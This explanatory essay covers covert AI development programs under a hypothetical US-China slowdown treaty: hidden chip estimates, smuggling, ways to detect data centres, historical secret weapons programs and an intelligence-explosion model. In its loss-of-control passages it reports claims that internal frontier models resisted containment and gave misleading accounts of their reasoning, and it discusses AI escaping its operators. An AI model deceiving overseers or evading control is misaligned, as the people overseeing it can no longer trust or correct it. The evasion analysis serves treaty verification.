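# How a covert AI development program could affect strategic stability and control

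## What is a covert AI program, and what would it put at risk?

A covert AI program is an effort to develop advanced artificial intelligence whose existence, scale or results its operators hide from other states, and often from the public and most of their own government. In the simplest case, a country secretly breaks an agreement. Suppose the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Each declares its large data centers, lets inspectors count the chips inside, and stops training models above an agreed size. But one of them leaves a building off its list and continues AI development there without slowing down. The building holds ten thousand chips that a front company bought before the agreement, draws power from a plant that officially serves an aluminum smelter, and houses a few hundred researchers who have stopped publishing.

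Writers on AI and international security worry that a covert program could have three consequences. The state running it could gain military capabilities that undermine deterrence between nuclear powers. Its researchers could lose control of the systems they build. AI systems could also take over the research and speed it up, producing the surge in capability that the agreement was supposed to prevent. How serious these risks are depends partly on what the program conceals and from whom.

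### What a program can hide

In the smelter case, the program's existence is secret. Another program might have a public name and a known director but hide its scale, meaning its chips, electricity and staff. With a third, outsiders might see the buildings but not know how capable the AI systems have become.

Capability is probably the hardest of these for outsiders to judge. A trained model is a file of numbers, and a data center looks much the same from above whether the model running in it is weak or strong. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, also points out that a model that fails at a task when it has little computing time to reason may succeed when it has a lot. So a state could know which model its rival has and still not know what that model can do with the computing power of a whole data center.

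How much a covert program matters depends on how it compares with the overt frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems and the largest computing resources that other states know about. A program far behind that frontier matters little. If a program is close to the frontier or past it, other governments are basing their plans on a false picture of AI capabilities. An agreement that stops the overt frontier from advancing makes it easier for a covert program to overtake it.

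A state that breaches an agreement with a hidden program gains ground it would not have gained in an open race, because other states have slowed down in reliance on its promise. Governments also run classified programs all the time, and these break no such promise when no agreement is in force. American intelligence agencies offer a partial example. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May on their shortage of advanced AI chips, which the White House declined to discuss. According to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, *White House Approves $9 Billion Secret AI Compute Plan for Spy Agencies*, the administration approved a classified request for about $9 billion to buy chips and the specialized data centers they need, subject to approval by Congress. The effort and its rough price became public, but the uses of the chips did not. Buying chips for spy agencies is also far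 from building frontier AI in secret. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how the US government might run a project closer to that. It has chapters on counterintelligence, personnel security and control of the AI itself, and some passages are blacked out in the published version.

A company's unreleased internal model is covert only in a loose sense, because companies keep models back for commercial and safety reasons, usually without meaning to deceive a foreign government. But the effect on outsiders can be similar, and we can observe it, unlike the smelter.

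On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model that the public could not use. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the model only as an "internal frontier model" and reports that each result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. The manuscripts came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems and fell into 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a version that a computer could check for logical validity, according to Techno-Science's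 *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Even with the withdrawals, OpenAI had published a large body of apparently new mathematics from a system that nobody outside the company could examine.

The episode fits a pattern of OpenAI reporting results from models it has not released. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows the industry, wrote on August 1 that ten earlier results had come from an internal version of Astra, which OpenAI then described as its next major model. In May the company had announced the disproof of a well-known conjecture in geometry, which it found while evaluating another unreleased model, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. A company can also withhold the results themselves. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI said on October 26 that a model had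 proved part of the Yang-Mills problem, a famous open question in mathematics and physics, but withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered it.

OpenAI advertised all of this, which a covert program would not do. Still, the case shows that a gap between internal and public capability can exist, and that outsiders learned of this one when the company chose to tell them. The gap may have grown since. OpenAI released a new public flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). A week later, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen unnamed sources who said that OpenAI and Anthropic had internal models far more powerful than anything they had released. Some people in the companies want to stop releasing frontier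 models and use them only in-house. That might be safer, but it would also make public models a much poorer guide to the most advanced models that exist.

### What it takes to build advanced AI

AI development depends mainly on chips, algorithms, data and skilled people. Chips do the arithmetic needed to train and run a model. Algorithms are the methods that turn that arithmetic into a capable system. The data include text, images, code and, increasingly, problems with checkable answers that a model can practice on. Skilled people decide which experiments to run, at least until AI systems can do that.

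Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into a common unit. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip that came to market in 2022. A newer chip that does 2.5 times the work of an H100 counts as 2.5 H100e, so the ten thousand chips beside the smelter amount to 25,000 H100e if they are of that kind. The conversion is rough because it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which also limit what a cluster can train. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million chips of this general type dedicated to AI, so ten thousand would be about 0.2% of them.

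What a covert program can achieve depends on its algorithms as well as its number of chips. As algorithms improve, the same computing power yields more capable AI. If better methods halve the computing needed to reach some level of performance, 25,000 H100e can do what 50,000 did before. This makes a slowdown harder to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, which are physical objects made in a small number of factories, but researchers can carry algorithmic ideas in their heads.

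### What stability means between nuclear powers

Strategic stability is a condition in which no major power has a strong incentive to strike first or to rush into an arms build-up. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, bases its definition on the incentive to strike first, which matters in a crisis. In a stable relationship, if both sides want to avoid war, neither feels pressure to launch before the other, so war should come only when someone deliberately chooses it. The incentive to build up arms matters in the years between crises, when each side asks whether falling behind would be fatal. One kind of stability can exist without the other. For example, countries with well-hidden submarines might build up missiles against each other for decades without either being tempted to fire in a crisis.

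Much of this depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Hard-to-find submarines and truck-mounted missile launchers provide it. A counterforce attack threatens it by targeting the opponent's nuclear forces and their command system rather than its cities. A government that believes its forces would survive such an attack can wait during a crisis, even when its warning systems show something alarming, but waiting becomes dangerous if it doubts that they would survive.

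Deterrence works in two ways. Deterrence by punishment persuades an opponent that an attack would bring unbearable retaliation, usually by second-strike forces. Deterrence by denial persuades the opponent that an attack would fail, for instance because defenses would stop it. The two can conflict, because a missile shield good enough to stop a rival's attack would also stop the rival's retaliation, the threat of which had deterred the shield's owner from attacking.

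A preventive attack, unlike a crisis strike, aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even if the rival has no plan to attack now. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, which applies nuclear-era thinking to AI, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. They worry that AI could lead states to consider such attacks again.

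### The three pathways

A covert AI program could undermine nuclear stability by speeding up military research. Pruet and colleagues offer a thought experiment in which AI, by 2030, makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast as before. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, and navies would be sending out submarines designed for an ocean in which they could still hide. Hendrycks and colleagues also consider advances in tracking mobile launchers and a missile defense that stops retaliation. If such an advance happens in the open, rivals have some time to respond with decoys, more launchers or new submarines. A covert program could take that time away. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, raises the serious objection that even superintelligent AI would struggle to disable every weapon in a large arsenal, and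 that the dozens of warheads left over could still destroy cities. But stability also depends on what governments believe about their forces. A program that nobody suspects causes no alarm until someone uses or discovers its results, but even a program that has achieved very little could cause trouble if others half suspect it exists.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot reliably correct or stop them. Training contributes to this risk because developers reward a model for high test scores, and a capable model can learn to get those scores in ways nobody wanted, including by getting around safety restrictions. People at OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills that their most advanced internal models had become difficult, "if not impossible," to contain or control in internal tests, and that some gave misleading accounts of their own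 reasoning. These claims are anonymous and outsiders cannot inspect the systems, so they deserve some caution. Anthropic's spokesperson did acknowledge on the record that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A system that escaped its operators in a covert program would endanger everyone, including states that had not prepared because they did not know it existed.

An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress that follows once AI systems do most AI research themselves, with each better system helping to build the next. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, a report for the military news site Defense One, writes that AI is already speeding up research and "potentially creating a runaway loop." The loop might not take hold, because each advance could be harder to find than the last and even the best researchers need chips to run experiments. Delaney argues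 in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if it does, a small initial lead could become a very large one. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is a system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important domain.

People who worry about covert programs sometimes speak of a *further* intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI research has begun to accelerate, governments or companies slow or halt it by treaty, through pressure or by their own decision, and a hidden program then starts the process again. That program could use the methods developed before the halt and perhaps copies of the models, which might already be able to do a good deal of research. A pause that begins late, just before AI can automate its own development, would therefore leave a cheat with less progress to make than an earlier pause would. The other parties, meanwhile, would have given up the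 pace that might have let them keep up.

The pathways reinforce one another. Suppose AI systems in the smelter building do in six months what human researchers would have done in five years. The state may come out with better submarine detection and better cyberweapons. It will also have systems that were largely designed by other AI systems, and its few hundred researchers will have had six months to understand them. The same hidden progress can therefore produce both a military lead and a control problem, and the lead gives the state a reason to use the systems before anyone has solved that problem.

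The two outcomes are also partly alternatives, since a state that has lost control of its AI does not have the lead. This may not reassure its rivals. Delaney observes that for China, an American superintelligence that escaped its operators' control would be no better than one that obeyed them. A rival that suspects either outcome might threaten sabotage, and fear of sabotage would give the program's managers another reason to keep it secret and work faster.

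The three dangers need not occur together. Mere suspicion of a covert program could unsettle a nuclear balance without an intelligence explosion, and operators could lose control of a system that gives them no military advantage.

No covert AI program of the kind in the smelter example is publicly known. The case for worrying about one rests on models of how AI progress works, analogies with past secret weapons programs, and what AI companies have disclosed or leaked about their own systems. Even for AI that militaries adopt openly, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concedes that there is too little evidence to assess its effect on nuclear risk empirically. None of the senior national security figures whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed claimed they could predict how AI would change international security. The lack of a known program is not very reassuring,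 because a well-hidden program would look the same from outside as no program.

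## How large a program could be hidden, and for how long?

Hidden chips can't be counted directly, so analysts estimate the size of a possible covert program from the chips that are unaccounted for. They take the world's total stock of AI chips, subtract those that inspectors could probably locate, and estimate how much of the rest one state could gather in secret. Their estimates range from about ten thousand H100e to nearly three million. Some of that range reflects real disagreement, but much of it arises because the estimates are for different years.

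### How many chips could go missing

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the United States and China agree to move their AI chips into data centers that both sides can inspect. The group estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, though American officials might still have strong suspicions. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the US government competently carries out its side of the plan.

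Those percentages apply to a much larger stock of chips than exists today. The scenario assumes a global stock of about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so 0.1% would be 200,000 H100e and 1.4% would be 2.8 million. The group's median is reportedly about 1.5 million H100e, not accounting for the chance that someone later discovers the program. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has 500,000 H100e. The forecasters say that they had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

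Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says in his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most chips are in data centers the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and the chip companies' customer records would lead to the rest. The missing 1.5% is slightly above the top of the group's interval, so Alexander's figure describes a bad case rather than the expected one.

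*Preventing covert ASI development in countries within our agreement*, a November 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a lower range. MIRI advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The post's author thought inspectors could find the vast majority of existing chips but guessed that 10,000 to 500,000 H100e would escape them, while conceding that "Nobody knows" the number. That range covers all undetected chips, so a single secret program would presumably have fewer.

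MIRI's range is far below the AI Futures Project's in absolute terms, but both groups give similar estimates of the share of the world's computing power that could evade an agreement. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by a research institute that tracks AI computing, implies that the world had about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. MIRI's guess would be 0.05% to 2.3% of that. The AI Futures Project gets a bigger hidden program mainly because its agreement starts when the world has about nine times as many chips.

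Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that outsiders can mostly detect data centers of about 10,000 H100e and above, as long as nobody is trying to hide them. If a state is trying to hide one, they cannot rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. The building beside the smelter, with 25,000 H100e, falls within this range.

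They also estimate a rough ceiling on the size of a hidden program. Public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. More research would probably account for much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million with no known owner. It is hard to imagine a single program holding all of them. However, the owner of a chip is often known when its location isn't. Researchers have matched only about 15% of the 20.2 million chips to particular buildings, partly because they concentrated on the biggest sites.

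| Source | What the figure covers | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Computing power China could divert before a deal with the United States | 0.1–1.4% of the world total (80% interval); median reportedly about 1.5 million H100e | Model; diversion starts a year early, both governments are competent, later discovery not counted |
| Astral Codex Ten | Existing chips that tracing would miss | 1.5% of the world total | Reports the AI Futures Project's work |
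| MIRI | All chips that escape monitoring | 10,000–500,000 H100e | One author's guess |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Size of a single hidden facility | Under about 10,000 H100e without concealment; 10,000–100,000 H100e possible with it | Physical signs of data centers, chiefly in satellite images |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Chips that nobody can place | About 1 million chips | Production figures minus chips with a traceable owner |

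None of these numbers comes from a trial in which one team hid a data center and another tried to find it. The 10,000 threshold rests on one open-source study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may well do better. The AI Futures Project and MIRI both want governments to sign an agreement of this kind, and governments are easier to persuade if cheating looks manageable. That is a reason to check their assumptions, though the AI Futures Project's estimate hardly makes its own plan look good.

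### What chip smuggling shows

Chip smuggling offers the closest thing to direct evidence of how large a program could be hidden. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China and 3% of the world's.

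Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. The first, based on exports, added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted from legitimate supply chains, a total of nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases make up most of that total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in servers through a front company, many of them to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's catalog of Megaspeed's sites showed only about 86,000. Epoch discounted the cases because some allegations might be false or overstated, then scaled up the result to account for undetected smuggling.

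The scaling is the weakest step. Epoch assumes investigators have found about a quarter of all diversion, with a range of 10% to 80%. It based the quarter partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling. This method gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100e.

On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of gray-market sellers in 2024, perhaps 38 to 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It then added an estimate for buyers who don't use a middleman and arrived at about 700,000 H100e. The two results are close, but this gives them only weak support because their ranges are so wide that some overlap was very likely. Epoch also cites two earlier estimates for comparison. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, and an analyst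 at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100e. These are only partial checks on Epoch's figure, since ChinaTalk's estimate starts from the think tank's and Epoch borrowed part of the think tank's method.

Very little of this traffic appears in public records. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 of them between July 2025 and January 2026, and that 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million in total were diverted between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. If Epoch's estimate is even roughly right, the true volume is far larger.

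Even if traders can smuggle 660,000 H100e past American controls, a government might not be able to hide that many for a secret program. Smugglers need to get the chips past exporters and customs officers, but selling them inside China is legal, so the buyer can install them in an ordinary data center. A covert program has to keep its chips hidden for years after they arrive, from intelligence services that have satellites, intercepts and informants.

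Smugglers also have to find customers. CNAS (2025), the same Washington think tank, notes that many online listings offer export-controlled chips, and that reporters have persuaded sellers to describe orders worth more than $100 million. A secret weapons program could not operate this openly. The US government also knows about some of the chips. In February 2026, a US official confirmed that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips despite the American ban, but would not say how the government had found out.

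The smuggled chips are also spread among many owners. Some sellers sell dozens or hundreds at a time to buyers who want them for their own purposes. Collecting a few hundred thousand of them for one program would take a second operation, which would probably be harder to hide than the smuggling.

In other respects a state would have an easier job than a smuggler. It could use chips from its own factories or from data centers it already controls, without importing any illegally. A covert program could therefore hide more or fewer chips than Epoch's 660,000. The figure still suggests that commercial records can be wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips, and inspectors would have to start from those records when they drew up the first inventory under an agreement.

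### What would give a program away

New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced circuits, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors in those plants could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data center. They also think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex. If they are right, most of the danger comes from chips that left the factory before the agreement began. China's growing domestic chip industry makes this less reassuring, because inspectors there would depend on access controlled by a government that might be cheating.

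Data centers contain a lot of specialized equipment besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests searching the records of the companies that supply it for signs of hidden sites. These records help most with finding a large program, because an order for a hundred thousand chips is a major event for a supplier, while an order for a few hundred is routine.

A large site is also visible from above, and its most telling feature is the cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100e fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square meters but give off about 10 megawatts of heat, so the building would need cooling towers or chillers out of proportion to its size. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. With a thousand H100e, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A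 hundred fit in a shipping container that looks like any other from the outside.

Koopmanschap and Barten report results that fit this pattern from a satellite-image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The classifier identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a very small number, and none of the data centers belonged to a state trying to fool the classifier.

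Public searches miss many AI supercomputers even when nobody is hiding them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public data on more than 500 and estimates that it captured 10% to 20% of those in existence. Researchers do better in countries with open records. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch's staff map American sites by combining satellite images with building permits and other local documents. A government hiding a data center would be unlikely to publish such records. Satellites may also show excavation without showing its purpose, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cautions that some detection methods cannot by themselves distinguish an underground data center from other underground construction.

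Electricity use could also reveal a hidden program. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, as much as a small city. At that rate, the AI Futures Project's median program would need nearly 2,000 megawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors, though the chips of 2029 should need far less. The world has about 500 data centers that can draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for an intelligence service to check. But between 10,000 and 30,000 can draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses also use that much power.

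Steady power use is another clue, because a data center draws nearly as much power at night as during the day. But so do cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and some factories, including smelters. To study the pattern in detail, inspectors would need records from the local utility, which may answer to the government they suspect. A state could also generate some of its power off the public grid.

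Chips become about 1.6 times as efficient each year, according to the same paper. After five years at that rate, the same computing needs about a tenth of the electricity. This makes a hidden program harder to find only if it can get new chips, because its old ones use as much power as before. The trend matters more for the timing of an agreement, since anyone who cheats on a later agreement will have more efficient chips.

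People may be the most serious problem for a secret program. A data center needs builders, electricians, technicians and guards as well as researchers, and any of them might talk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft treaty behind MIRI's estimate, therefore includes interviews and whistleblower protection as well as physical monitoring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) adds that inspectors have fairly few experts to track, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance frontier AI. It suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, and paying informants as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, through a program that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

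Researchers can reveal a secret program when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to warn Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. Such silence would be a weaker clue now, because leading AI companies already keep many of their best methods secret. A smaller program needs fewer people, and a program whose AI systems do most of the research needs even fewer. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers.

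Intelligence services could also intercept communications or follow the money that pays for chips and staff. It is hard to judge from public information how well this would work. Koopmanschap and Barten do not try to estimate the smallest program that interception could find, because operators can suppress the signals it depends on. A team in one building with little outside contact would presumably leave little to intercept, but it would still have to recruit people and buy equipment.

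Several weak signs together can make a strong case. If four methods each had a 30% chance of exposing a program, and succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one would work would be 76%. In practice, they would often fail together, because shrinking a program weakens all of them and a government that controls the power company probably controls building permits too.

Some AI research is too small to detect reliably. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had worked out about half of them using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, and he considers AI research harder to detect overall than the secret weapons programs of the past. However, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers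 working at the frontier would eventually want far more chips to test them.

### Spreading a program out and keeping it running

A developer might hide a large program by spreading it over many small sites, which are hard to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes decentralized training, in which developers train one model across many smaller clusters, as a growing difficulty for inspectors. MIRI's draft treaty would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and a violator might try to keep every site below that limit.

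MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports a simulation of this strategy. The results led MIRI to add a memory limit to its definition of a cluster that owners must register. The change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model across unregistered sites and requires five times as many sites. The operation would then need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one to install and maintain the equipment. MIRI concludes that the network would be very unlikely to stay secret, because one informant or one lucky inspection could expose the other sites.

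Dispersal makes each site harder to see but increases the number of people who know something about the program. MIRI's conclusion still seems a little too confident. A technician who services one cabinet of computers may not know what it is part of. The simulation also extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried, and better methods for training over slow connections would reduce the penalty. Scher, whose work informs the same treaty, would restrict research on decentralized training partly for this reason.

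A hidden stock of chips also shrinks as chips fail. MIRI's November 2025 post relies on this to reduce the number of unmonitored chips over time, but its author knows of no good estimate of the failure rate. If 10% failed each year, about 59,000 of 100,000 chips would still work after five years and 35,000 after ten. The operators could look for replacements, but every purchase would again risk discovery, and with inspectors in the factories there might be few chips to buy. These losses could cripple a program over a long agreement but would do little to one that needed only two or three years.

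### How long past programs stayed secret

No hidden AI program has come to light, so the evidence on how long one could last comes from hidden weapons programs. The Soviet Union promised to give up germ weapons when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but it then expanded its program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made vaccines and medicines.

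The Soviet biological weapons program's first major failure of secrecy came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected a leak and said so publicly in 1980. This was the first serious public accusation, and it came eight years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Some Western scientists still found the meat story plausible for years afterward. Western governments learned the scale of the program only in 1989, seventeen years after the signing, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described it. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

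Biopreparat's tens of thousands of staff kept its secret well enough for a decade and a half, which suggests that a large staff does not make secrecy impossible. They lived in a police state that few citizens could leave, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors they could have told. The agreements that MIRI and the AI Futures Project propose would have inspectors, and satellite images are now far better. But a covert AI program, like Biopreparat, would use equipment that also has innocent uses. A fermenter can make vaccines or anthrax, and the same chips can run a customer-service model or train a forbidden one. An accident in an AI program might also be harder to detect. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people, and epidemiologists later traced the deaths to a narrow strip downwind of the plant, whereas a failed experiment in an AI lab might leave no evidence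 outside the building.

Iraq is the more worrying precedent for a treaty with inspections, because it hid a nuclear weapons program while being inspected. It belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its declared nuclear material. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly set out to enrich uranium for a bomb. Inspectors kept regularly visiting the Tuwaitha research center to examine the declared material, while Iraqi scientists did undeclared work in other buildings on the site.

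Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program lasted about ten years. Western governments knew that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons, but they badly misjudged the scale of the program and missed one of its main methods. Iraq was using calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient, so foreign analysts were not looking for them. When the air war over Iraq began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites. Inspectors later found more than twenty. They could do so because Iraq had lost the war, the United Nations had given them far wider powers, and a defector had helped.

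So checking declared sites may reveal little about undeclared ones, even next door. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends checking that data centers have no hidden rooms where operators could keep extra chips. As with the calutrons, monitors might miss an AI program that used older chips or an unfamiliar training method, because they are mainly looking for large buildings full of the newest hardware. The right to inspect undeclared sites helps only if governments use it. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal, but that none has ever done so.

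After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, the IAEA began taking dust samples from nuclear facilities, because enriching uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify long afterward. Training an AI model leaves no comparable residue in a data center. Inspectors could look for logs and saved models, but operators can erase or remove those, and the chips look much the same whatever they have computed.

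The Soviet Union hid its progress toward an atomic bomb so well that American intelligence thought 1953 the most likely date for its first one. But it could not test a bomb without putting radioactive debris into the air. The first Soviet test took place on August 29, 1949. An American weather plane collected debris over the North Pacific on September 3, scientists worked out where it had come from, and President Truman announced the test on September 23, less than a month after the explosion. Training an AI system produces no debris, and a data center looks no different on the day its model passes some dangerous threshold, so other governments might get their first clue only when someone used the model.

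Two cases are too few to establish a typical time to discovery. Both are famous because the concealment worked for so long, so they are poor evidence about programs that intelligence services catch early. Any comparable program that a government is still keeping secret is also missing from the record. The history does suggest that even very large programs can stay hidden for years, and that outsiders tend to have suspicions long before they have proof.

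How long a program would last depends on its annual chance of being caught, which nobody knows. If the chance were 10% a year, about a third of programs would survive for ten years. At 30% a year, fewer than 3% would. The AI Futures Project thinks that other countries would very probably discover a program of 500,000 H100e. In its scenario, they are confident by 2040 that none exists, partly because they have developed much better lie detectors. The CIA and the National Security Agency already require polygraph tests for all their staff, Scher observes, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening people.

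## Could a hidden program set off an intelligence explosion?

A hidden program that can't buy more chips could set off an intelligence explosion only if its AI systems improved AI software so quickly that progress kept accelerating on the same hardware. Economists and forecasters have modeled how this could happen, but nobody has observed it, and some of the numbers in their models are little better than guesses.

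### How AI research could speed itself up

Suppose the AI systems in the smelter building can do everything its few hundred researchers do. They devise ways to train and run AI models with less computing, write the code, test it and keep the changes that work. After some months they find a method that halves the computing needed to run an equally capable model. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers, or a similar number of more capable ones, and the stronger team looks for the next improvement.

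A stronger team doesn't guarantee faster progress, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first and later ones take more work. Whether progress speeds up depends on how much more efficient AI software becomes each time the total research effort put into it, by people and AI systems combined, doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, progress on fixed hardware accelerates. If it less than doubles, progress slows down even when AI systems do all the research.

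Let S be cumulative research effort, A be software efficiency, and r be the number of times A doubles when S doubles, so A is proportional to Sʳ. With a fixed stock of chips, AI systems supply research effort in proportion to A, so S grows each year by an amount proportional to Sʳ. As a percentage of S, that growth is proportional to Sʳ⁻¹, which rises over time if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency would take if the first one took a year.

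| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |

With r at 2, the equations give infinite efficiency after about 41 months. Real software would reach some limit first, so the early doublings are more informative than that endpoint. With r at 1.2, progress accelerates, but the first five doublings still take four years, so a program could meet the condition without producing what most people would call an explosion.

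Eth and Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the feedback from AI improving AI could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. If they are right, the first AI systems able to do all of AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months, without extra chips.

The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine smart enough to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why it might not. Even if AI systems fully automated research, new ideas could become harder to find faster than the systems improved. Progress could also speed up only temporarily if the systems improved just part of the process. For example, if a training method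 has two necessary steps that each use half the computing, cutting one step's computing to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Similarly, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast.

AI systems will probably help most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at optimizing AI software but not at the messier tasks that matter to the rest of the world. A hidden program might make its software much more efficient and still have systems that are mediocre at most other things.

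The strength of the loop depends on the whole research process, so no particular level of machine intelligence is enough to start it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point and lists delays between research and deployment, and the exhaustion of good research ideas, among the factors that existing work has not precisely determined. A very capable model could still fail to start the loop if each experiment took months.

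### Do experiments hold research back?

AI research takes experiments as well as thinking, because researchers have to train models to find out whether their ideas work. A program that doubles the number of AI systems doing its research doesn't get twice as many chips for experiments. It may even have fewer, since the extra systems also need chips to run on.

AI companies act as if experiments matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models it released, and the other 90% for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

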